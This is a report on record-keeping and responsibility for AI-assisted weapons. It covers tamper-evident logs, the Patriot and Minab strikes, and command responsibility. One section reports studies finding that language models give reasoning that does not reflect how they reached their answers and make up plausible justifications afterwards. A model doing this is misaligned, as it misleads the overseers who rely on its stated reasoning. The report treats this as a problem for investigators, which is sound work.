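People use "traceability" to mean knowing what happened, which rule or person authorised it, or why a neural network gave its output. A record may establish one of these well without helping to establish the others. Aircraft 2 launched a missile at minute 40, and order 2 permitted the attack, but nobody has yet established why the recognition software gave a vehicle a 96% score.

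*Faramesh* (2026) describes a log for software agents that holds only authorisation decisions. On aircraft 2, such a log would show that the authority check allowed the attack, but not whether the missile launched or where it landed. A flight recorder would record the launch but not whether the authority check had allowed it.

A record can also show that a person acted without showing that they authorised the result. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a click on a confirmation button, but the server that issues permissions has no matching approval, so the click alone does not satisfy the firm's policy. Likewise, pressing "approve" authorises an attack only if the signed approval names the specific aircraft and target. *Mandato* (2026) makes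 this easier to check by storing, with each decision, the exact permissions and versions that applied and the result of every rule.

### Tamper-evident logs

Anyone who controls a computer can edit an ordinary log file. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable with hashes. A hash is a short code that software computes from a piece of data, and it changes completely if anyone alters the data. Each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before:

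*h*<sub>*n*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*n*−1</sub>, entry *n*)

If someone edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one that entry 501 depends on, and the chain breaks there. *KYA* (2026) traces the technique to Bellare and Yee (1997) and Schneier and Kelsey (1998). In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break and whether an entry is missing or altered.

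The chain alone does not stop a forger, who can edit entry 500 and then recompute every later hash. The system that Bindschaedler and colleagues tested added about 48 microseconds per entry. At that speed, a forger could rebuild all 24,000 entries that aircraft 2 had written by minute 40 in just over a second. The forgery can be detected only if someone else holds a later hash from the original chain. Aircraft 2 should therefore send its latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, to headquarters every few seconds. With the last hash that arrived before the link failed at minute 26, headquarters can detect changes to roughly the first 15,600 entries. To make changes to later entries detectable too, the aircraft can exchange hashes with one another.

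Even a perfect chain proves only that nobody has changed the entries since the hash left the aircraft. The entries may still be false, because if the software labelled a lorry "launcher", the chain preserves the mistake. The log may also be incomplete, because an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the numbering. Zhao therefore treats completeness and integrity as separate conditions. *Mandato* says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but that can be true only of decisions that reached the log.

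To test whether a device's log is complete, investigators need a second record that the device did not write. On an aircraft, the simplest is the number of missiles left on the rack. If aircraft 2 took off with two missiles and landed with one, but its log contains no release, the log is incomplete. A counter in the rack's own electronics would be better because it could also store the time of each release.

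Zhao's method also helps a force avoid claiming too much. Suppose the force wants to claim that every missile release in the mission had a valid permission. One confirmed release without a valid permission contradicts the claim, even if half the logs are missing. To support the claim, the force must account for every release by all twelve aircraft. If aircraft 9 crashed and nobody has recovered its missiles or its log, the claim remains undecided.

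### Clocks and merging

After the aircraft land, the staff have twelve logs from aircraft that were partly out of contact with one another and whose clocks show different times. An ordinary quartz clock may drift by about 20 parts per million, or 72 milliseconds in an hour, so two clocks drifting in opposite directions could be 144 milliseconds apart after an hour. If each aircraft writes ten entries a second, that difference can reverse the apparent order of two entries. The clock on an underwater vehicle could be wrong by 52 seconds after 30 days out of contact.

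A false satellite time signal could do more damage by moving a clock several minutes at once. The aircraft should store the satellite time together with a running count from its own oscillator, which no outside signal can reset. Comparing the two would then show any sudden jump in the satellite time.

Messages are better evidence of the order of events than clocks, because an aircraft cannot receive a message before another has sent it. Each aircraft can number its log entries and attach the current number to every message. Suppose aircraft 7 relays the hold order at its entry 22,810, when aircraft 1 has reached 22,790. When aircraft 1 receives the message, it numbers its next entry 22,811, so everything it records afterwards has a higher number than the relay.

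With a single counter, a higher number does not show that an aircraft had received a lower-numbered entry. Aircraft 2 had also passed 22,811 by minute 40, although it had heard nothing about the hold. A vector clock solves this by storing, for each aircraft, the latest entry number it has received from every other aircraft, directly or through others. If the highest number that aircraft 2 had for aircraft 7 at minute 40 was 15,600, then nothing aircraft 2 had logged by then could have depended on the relay. Twelve four-byte numbers add only 48 bytes to an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a single counter, which is enough for one recorder but not for a group that splits up.

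Their recorder has another feature worth copying. When one agent gives another a task, the second agent's log includes the hash of the first agent's entry. If aircraft 1 stores the hash of aircraft 7's relay entry, investigators can later detect any change to that entry.

The staff should keep the twelve original logs unaltered and build the combined timeline as a separate document. Where neither clocks nor messages show which of two events came first, the staff should mark the order as unknown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping such records coherent. The search aircraft coordinate themselves during jamming, so the commander has to give this job to a named person.

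### Capture and destruction

An enemy who shoots down aircraft 2 and recovers its memory could learn the search pattern, the confidence threshold and perhaps the operators' position. He could also publish an altered log in which the aircraft appears to have attacked a bus on purpose. The hashes that other aircraft hold would expose changes to anything aircraft 2 wrote before its last exchange with them, but after the capture he can add any entries he wants. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit for any computer that an attacker fully controls.

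The aircraft can encrypt each entry with headquarters' public key. Only headquarters holds the key that decrypts the entries, so an enemy who captures the aircraft cannot read them. The aircraft still needs a secret key to sign its entries, but it can replace that key every minute and erase the old one. An enemy who extracts the current key then cannot forge entries from earlier in the flight. These precautions give the force less reason to make a captured aircraft wipe its memory, which would also destroy the force's own evidence.

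A missile or explosive drone destroys any record it carries when it explodes. The launching aircraft can store everything up to the release, but a missile that steers itself makes its last corrections after that. During a 40-second flight, it could send one 20-kilobyte picture a second back to the aircraft, or 800 kilobytes in total. This requires 160 kilobits a second over a short distance, which may be possible even when jamming has cut the longer link to the operators.

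Small attack drones with terminal guidance have no launching aircraft nearby to record the attack. Their operators can record the video that reaches the ground, but jamming often cuts it off before the final approach. A record of the final approach is needed most, but that part of the flight is the least likely to be recorded unless another drone films it.

### Reading rules and explaining models

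The authority check on aircraft 2 consists of rules, so anyone can follow its record. For example, an entry might give the result as "hold" and the reason as an uncertain position. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed recording the internal states of a robot's ethical governor so that an investigator could "discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision". This works if the fault is in the rules, but if aircraft 2 hit a lorry, its record might show eight rules applied correctly to a wrong label.

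The label comes from a neural network, which combines the pixels of an image using millions of numbers it learned in training. Engineers can save all those numbers without learning why the network called this vehicle a launcher. But they can run the stored image through the same network again, then alter parts of the image and see how the score changes. If covering the load lowers the score from 96% to 40%, while covering the cab makes no difference, the load was probably decisive. Engineers can run this test only if the aircraft kept the original image and the force kept the exact version of the network.

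Ready-made explanations need more caution, including heat maps that supposedly show which parts of an image influenced the result. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones and found that several popular methods still produced much the same map. Such a map may look convincing because it outlines a vehicle, even if it has little to do with how the network reached its answer.

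Hand-written rules are poor at recognising vehicles in camera images, so a force cannot avoid the problem by giving up learned models. The authority check limits the problem because its rules about what the aircraft may do with a label remain readable. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* notes that legal reviews of such weapons depend heavily on whether reviewers can predict, explain and trace what the software does.

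#### What language models say about their reasoning

A language model that helps to translate orders or rank targets can also write out its reasoning step by step, in a text known as a chain of thought. Several years of experiments suggest that this text may not be the reason for the output, so a record that stores it as the reason could be wrong.

As *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that they could influence a model's answers by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options, without any corresponding change in the stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by inserting mistakes, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. If the answer stays the same despite mistakes or filler, the model probably did not depend on the reasoning. If the model did depend on it, a paraphrase with the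 same meaning should leave the answer unchanged.

Later work reports similar findings. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and that some keep producing "performative" reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal circuits, which found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

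Other evidence is more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the test used only one type of hint on one set of questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, so the reasoning given for a complicated route plan may be more trustworthy than the reasoning given for a quick judgment that a vehicle is a launcher.

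Checking that a model's stated reasoning makes sense does not show an investigator whether that reasoning produced the answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out that a consistent chain of steps may be genuine or may be an explanation after the fact, and that telling the two apart requires changing a step to see whether the answer changes accordingly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) instead looks for differences in the model's internal states, which an outside investigator could examine only with access to the model.

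Experts disagree about whether to store this text. The Singapore Consensus recommends logging it, including rejected plans. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, raises privacy problems and may breach suppliers' contracts. Text takes up little storage, so a force that has the right to keep it should probably do so and label it as the model's output. It may contain a useful clue, such as a mistaken statement about which road is closed, but investigators need to confirm it by rerunning the model.

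### Standards and fielded systems

Existing military requirements for recorders mostly concern flying. A US Department of Defense handbook bases them on the need to recover data when an aircraft crashes or is lost at sea. The first edition of NATO's *STANAG 4671*, since replaced, covered flight recorders on uncrewed aircraft "if required". These recorders had to store airspeed, altitude, direction and a universal time signal, survive a crash as far as possible, and stop erasing data within ten minutes of impact. The list of required data did not include targets or confidence scores. However, reviewers were told to consider whether any novel feature of an aircraft called for extra data, and software that selects targets would seem to qualify.

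Civil proposals go further. ASSURE's *Identify Flight Recorder Requirements for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration* (2024), a report for the US aviation regulator but not official policy, recommends mandatory logging of an AI system's sensor inputs, decision pathways and commands, with a second recorder or backup transmission. It describes ordinary SD cards as practical for small drones. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that drones still have no equivalent of the traceability rules for vehicle software.

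*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for recording a social robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers used such a recorder alongside witness statements to investigate a mock accident with a wearable robot.

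According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard for AI logs, had reached its final draft by June 2026, while a related European standard was still out for comment. Both support Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which will require high-risk systems to record events automatically from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) observes that the Act does not define a method for proving which version of a model was running. Under Senator Kelly's bill in the U.S. Senate, the proposed duty to keep records of target selection would also cover operators' actions.

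The closest example to a fielded system is the software for the US Air Force's new uncrewed combat aircraft. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026) reports that Shield AI's Hivemind produces "auditable logs" from independent safety monitors, and that Anduril's development and testing of its Lattice software generate traceable performance data. In February 2026 an Anduril Fury aircraft switched between the two programs mid-flight, so a usable record would have to show which program was in control at each moment. The article does not describe what the logs contain or any attempt to reconstruct a decision from them. No public evidence shows that a fielded weapon keeps all the entries in the table for aircraft 2.

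### A data budget for the search mission

Suppose each aircraft writes ten 2-kilobyte entries a second and films at 5 megabits a second. Its own link to the operators carries 64 kilobits, or 8 kilobytes, a second.

| One aircraft, one hour | Amount | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | 72 megabytes | 2.5 hours |
| Video | 2.25 gigabytes | 78 hours |
| Capacity of the link | 28.8 megabytes | 1 hour |

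A cheap memory card easily holds the 2.3 gigabytes, but even without jamming, the link could carry only 40% of the log and none of the video. The jamming from minute 26 to minute 50 leaves 28.8 megabytes of the log unsent, which would take an hour to transmit, and the mission has only ten minutes left. Before take-off, the aircraft therefore needs to be given an order of priority for sending data.

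| Priority | What aircraft 2 sends or keeps | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send at once | Attack alert with order number, label, time, position and latest hash | 500 bytes | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Send at once | One picture of the target | 50 kilobytes | 6 seconds |
| Send next | All log entries for the 30 seconds around the attack | 600 kilobytes | 75 seconds |
| Summarise | One line for each of about 76 vehicles it has labelled | 15 kilobytes | 2 seconds |
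| Store until landing | Full log and video | 2.3 gigabytes | Copied by cable |

If the link is down, anything due to be sent "at once" goes to the nearest aircraft in range, which keeps a copy and passes it on. Once contact returns, the operators can receive the alert, picture, log extract and summary in about 83 seconds. Twenty seconds of full-quality video would take 26 minutes to send, but the same clip at a twentieth of the data rate would take 78 seconds and might be enough to tell a launcher from a bus.

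The software that may have mislabelled a vehicle also determines what the summary says about it. To help offset this weakness, the aircraft could also send ten small pictures of vehicles picked at random. At 20 kilobytes each, they would take another 25 seconds to send. Each line of the summary should also include the number of the full entry, so that someone can check it after the aircraft lands.

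If all twelve aircraft had to share one link, only seven could send their packages in the last ten minutes, at 83 seconds each, and the aircraft that had fired should go first. After landing, the staff have to copy about 28 gigabytes from the twelve aircraft before anyone reuses the memory cards. If aircraft 2 never lands, they will have only its 666-kilobyte package and whatever its neighbours recorded.

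## Investigating a wrong strike and assigning responsibility

Suppose the picture from aircraft 2 shows that its missile hit a lorry carrying steel pipes and killed the driver. The force has to find out what went wrong and whether anyone should answer for the death. These aims can conflict, because people who fear punishment tend to tell investigators less.

After a real strike on a school in Iran, the UN human rights chief said those who carried it out must investigate "promptly, impartially, transparently and thoroughly" (Arab News, *UN demands 'justice' after Iran school strike*). To be impartial, the inquiry into aircraft 2 should exclude anyone who approved the mission or supplied its software.

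### The strike at minute 40

The investigators should establish what happened before they judge anyone. They begin with the aircraft's decision record and check it against outside evidence, such as the wreck of the lorry and eyewitness accounts of the explosion.

The investigators then compare the events with the commander's intent and the permission in force. Aircraft 2 fired in the northern half, before the permission expired, at a vehicle its software had labelled "launcher" with 96% confidence. It had not received the hold order. The strike was therefore within its permission but went against the commander's purpose of destroying launchers. The authority check probably worked, so the investigators should look for an error in the label or in the permission itself.

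| Where the error may have entered | Possible error | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The training images included few lorries with long loads | Count them, then retrain with more and see whether the label changes |
| Design | The software decides from too few pictures | Run the stored images through version 7 again, adding more views of the lorry |
| Order | The permission covered a road full of lorries | Compare it with the traffic report the commander had at minute 25 |
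| Device | A cracked lens or a memory fault distorted the result | Inspect the aircraft and run its images on a healthy computer |
| Supervision | An operator had seen the same mistake earlier and told nobody | Review the requests from the first 26 minutes |

Several of these may be true at once. To find out who could have prevented the strike, the investigators ask what each person knew, what that person could have done at the time, and whether that action would have saved the driver. The operators could do nothing once the link failed. The commander's hold would have saved the driver if it had reached aircraft 2, although she sent it because of the buses, not because of him. The staff could have had an aircraft climb to listen every five minutes instead of every ten, but choosing ten was a mistake only if a sensible officer would have seen the need for five before take-off.

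Suppose the review shows that one operator refused two attack requests, at minutes 12 and 19, because the supposed launcher was a lorry carrying pipes. He missed the best chance to prevent the strike if he told nobody, but if he told the commander, she missed it when she renewed the permission at minute 25.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, published by the UK Ministry of Defence in 2004, concluded that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether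 to fire, and did so in what they believed was self-defence.

The board found contributing causes in almost every part of the system. The classification rules were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. Their battery's communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they were partly disconnected and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

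Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that the track was false and the launchers were on standby. The crew received an order to bring them to "ready", and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking him, without hurting anyone.

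In 2005, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The task force also found that the system operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack, and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

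### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168, and there has been no final count, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

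The US military was planning strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to US officials, Maven helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons for them. With Maven's help, US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers had gone, and the school had three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. But people who knew the investigation's preliminary findings told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when Central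 Command, which was running the war, received the data.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, out of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development platform contained the warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, had already told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

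A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and found no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the mission as saying that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's finding of "the requisite mental element of recklessness". This means that US forces aimed at the building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, but not necessarily knowing it was a school.

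The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected it. US officials had not replied to the mission's requests for information. The published accounts also differ about what the mistaken intelligence was. *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story published by Ynet, says the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This error differs from relying on an old label for a building, though both could have occurred. The two errors need different checks because a report of someone's whereabouts can be wrong within an hour, while a building's use may change over years.

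#### Whether AI was at fault

According to O'Connor, news reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The evidence for over-reliance on AI is the weakest. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought the base had probably been on a target list that US staff had built over decades, subject to scrutiny by military lawyers. People would also have reviewed the base a day or two before the strike. An internet search could have revealed the school, and Albergotti argues that AI would have been less likely to miss it.

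Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time, and Albergotti says Claude's job was to scan and summarise documents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Anthropic could not see what military users asked the model, so his answer is plausible, but the company may also have little evidence to give an inquiry.

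If CNN's sources are right, the software displayed a warning and people ignored it, which is almost the opposite of trusting the machine too much. AI could still have contributed by increasing the number of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that staff have an "exceedingly small" window to review each one. GZERO Media adds the fair caution that people blame AI even when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

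The Pentagon has records that could settle much of this. The military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, a US official told the Associated Press (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An independent investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and in June President Trump said that "mistakes are made". Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had still not published them.

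Outsiders can be fairly confident that a US strike hit the building and that officials had not properly verified the target. They cannot tell whether Maven recommended the target that day, whether Claude summarised any document about it, or who decided not to re-check it.

### Command responsibility

International criminal law can hold commanders guilty of crimes that their subordinates commit. A court must find that the commander had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent them or have the offenders punished. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a stricter standard for military commanders, who can be liable if they "should have known".

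Courts have disagreed about how much a commander who is out of contact with her troops can be expected to know. In 1945 an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. He said that the American advance had cut his communications, so he had not known of the crimes and could not have stopped them. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene. Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that the Americans had destroyed Yamashita's control over his army and then charged him with failing to exercise it.

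Later judges have paid more attention to a commander's circumstances. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeals chamber acquitted the Congolese commander Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do to control his troops from another country. Judges also try to avoid hindsight. An American tribunal at Nuremberg judged the German general Lothar Rendulic on the situation as it appeared to him, and acquitted him of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were about to follow him.

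On the search mission, the commander's knowledge matters most at minute 25, when she renewed the permission. Losing the link a minute later does not excuse her for ignoring what she already knew, especially since she expected jamming. If the operator had told her about the two lorries, she had clear notice of the risk. If he had not, investigators should ask whether she had told her operators to report such mistakes. Her hold order at minute 36 counts in her favour, even though it failed.

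The force also affects what the commander of the search mission can know. Trabucco and Larsen's *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (2025) recommends giving Danish commanders enough information about the training, testing and risks of AI decision-support systems to act as a reasonable commander would. If officials at headquarters withheld the recognition software's error rate from her, they may bear more responsibility for the strike than she does.

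The doctrine is hard to apply to machines, however, because aircraft 2 cannot commit a crime for which its commander could answer. A prosecutor would more likely have to show that the commander herself launched an unlawful attack with a guilty state of mind. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who carelessly signed a permission might therefore face discipline under her own country's military law without being guilty of a war crime.

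### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem is not only in the wording of statutes. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. When a machine learns from data, its makers lose some of that control and its users may never have had it, so nobody meets the conditions for blame if the machine does harm.

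Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that the programmers could not fairly be blamed for a wrong strike if they had warned that the weapon would sometimes choose the wrong target. Nor could the commander, who gave it a lawful task and could not predict this choice. Blaming the machine would make no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, since fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

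A common reply is that, before any such weapon reaches the battlefield, people choose the training images, approve the tests, buy the weapon and authorise its use. Devitt describes the legal link that this chain of decisions needs, in which a human directs the system's activities and is accountable for its behaviour.

The reply shows that there are always people to question, but it doesn't answer Matthias and Sparrow's claim that none of them knew enough to deserve blame. Each of the hundreds of people in the chain may have made a small and reasonable contribution to a terrible result. The disagreement therefore depends on what those people could have foreseen.

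### When everyone followed the rules

Suppose the inquiry into aircraft 2 finds that nobody broke a rule. Testers completed the required trials and reported that 99% of "launcher" labels were correct. The weapon passed its senior review, the commander read the report and checked the traffic before signing, and no operator had seen a mistake.

The trials, however, had used equal numbers of launchers and lorries. On the mission, lorries were so much more common that about half the vehicles labelled as launchers were actually lorries. Anyone with the test report and the traffic count could have worked this out. The people who could have prevented the strike therefore include whoever wrote a test rule that ignored the mix of vehicles, and the staff who passed on the 99% figure without questioning it. Probably none of them committed a crime, but they should have to explain their decisions and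 change the rule.

Now suppose the staff did the calculation for a quieter road, where they expected 20 lorries to pass during the permission. With a 1% error rate, the chance of at least one false label is:

1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> ≈ 18%

The commander accepted that risk because she believed a launcher was about to fire at a city. The software had mislabelled a lorry, and its driver died. She could not have predicted which lorry it would mislabel, but she knew the odds and accepted them, much as she would if she ordered artillery fire near a road. Sparrow's argument is unconvincing here. The commander is responsible for her choice, even if a court finds it lawful.

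The argument is stronger if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure. For example, an unusual pattern of rust might have caused the software to misidentify the vehicle despite honest and thorough testing. Blaming an individual would then be unfair, as it would be if a shell with a hidden defect fell short. The state can still investigate, apologise and compensate the driver's family, but this may not satisfy people who want someone to bear personal blame. This excuse also covers only the first such strike. After that, the force knows about the rust, and a commander who ignores a warning about it can be blamed for the next one.

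### Changing orders, software and training

An inquiry that only identifies who was at fault may leave the cause of the wrong strike uncorrected. The table lists changes that would follow from the findings in the three cases, assuming CNN's account of Minab is correct.

| Finding | Orders | Software | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot: broad classification rules and a crew without the wider air picture | Restrict automatic fire when few enemy missiles are likely | Narrow the rules to the expected threat | Practise recognising false alarms |
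| Minab: officials skipped re-verification | Set a maximum age for the evidence behind each target | Block an outdated target until a named person re-verifies it | Practise removing targets when time is short |
| Aircraft 2: test results assumed the wrong mix of vehicles | Prohibit unsupervised attacks on busy roads | Retrain on lorries with long loads | Teach staff to calculate how many labels will be wrong |

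The changes need to address the general weakness as well as the exact mistake. The second Patriot shootdown involved a false ballistic missile, so a new rule about anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented it. Changes also take work. If an analyst needed two hours to re-verify a target, checking 1,000 targets would take 250 eight-hour shifts. That is a lot to do just before a war, but much less of a burden if staff spread it over years as the target list grows.

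More training also has limits. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations, but analysts who questioned the target at Minab would also have needed the time and authority to stop the strike.

#### An incident repository

The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository's main advantage is that it can reveal patterns too rare for one unit to notice. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 500. A unit that makes 100 flights has an 82% chance of never seeing it, but twenty such units would see it four times between them on average. If they pooled their reports, an engineer could compare the four cases and perhaps find that all happened at dusk.

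Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than deaths. The operator's refusals at minutes 12 and 19 would each deserve a report. So would an attack that the authority check blocked and that later proved to be aimed at a lorry. The repository also needs the total number of flights and labels, because without these totals a unit that reports its mistakes honestly will look more dangerous than one that hides them.

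Civil aviation offers a model for getting honest reports. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An armed force could make a similar distinction. The operator could report the lorries without fear of punishment, but nobody could use the repository to escape prosecution for a deliberate attack on civilians.

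The repository would still omit errors that nobody looks for. A jammed aircraft may hit a lorry and record a destroyed launcher, and unless someone checks the wreck, the mistake will count as a success. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He added that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools that help prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.
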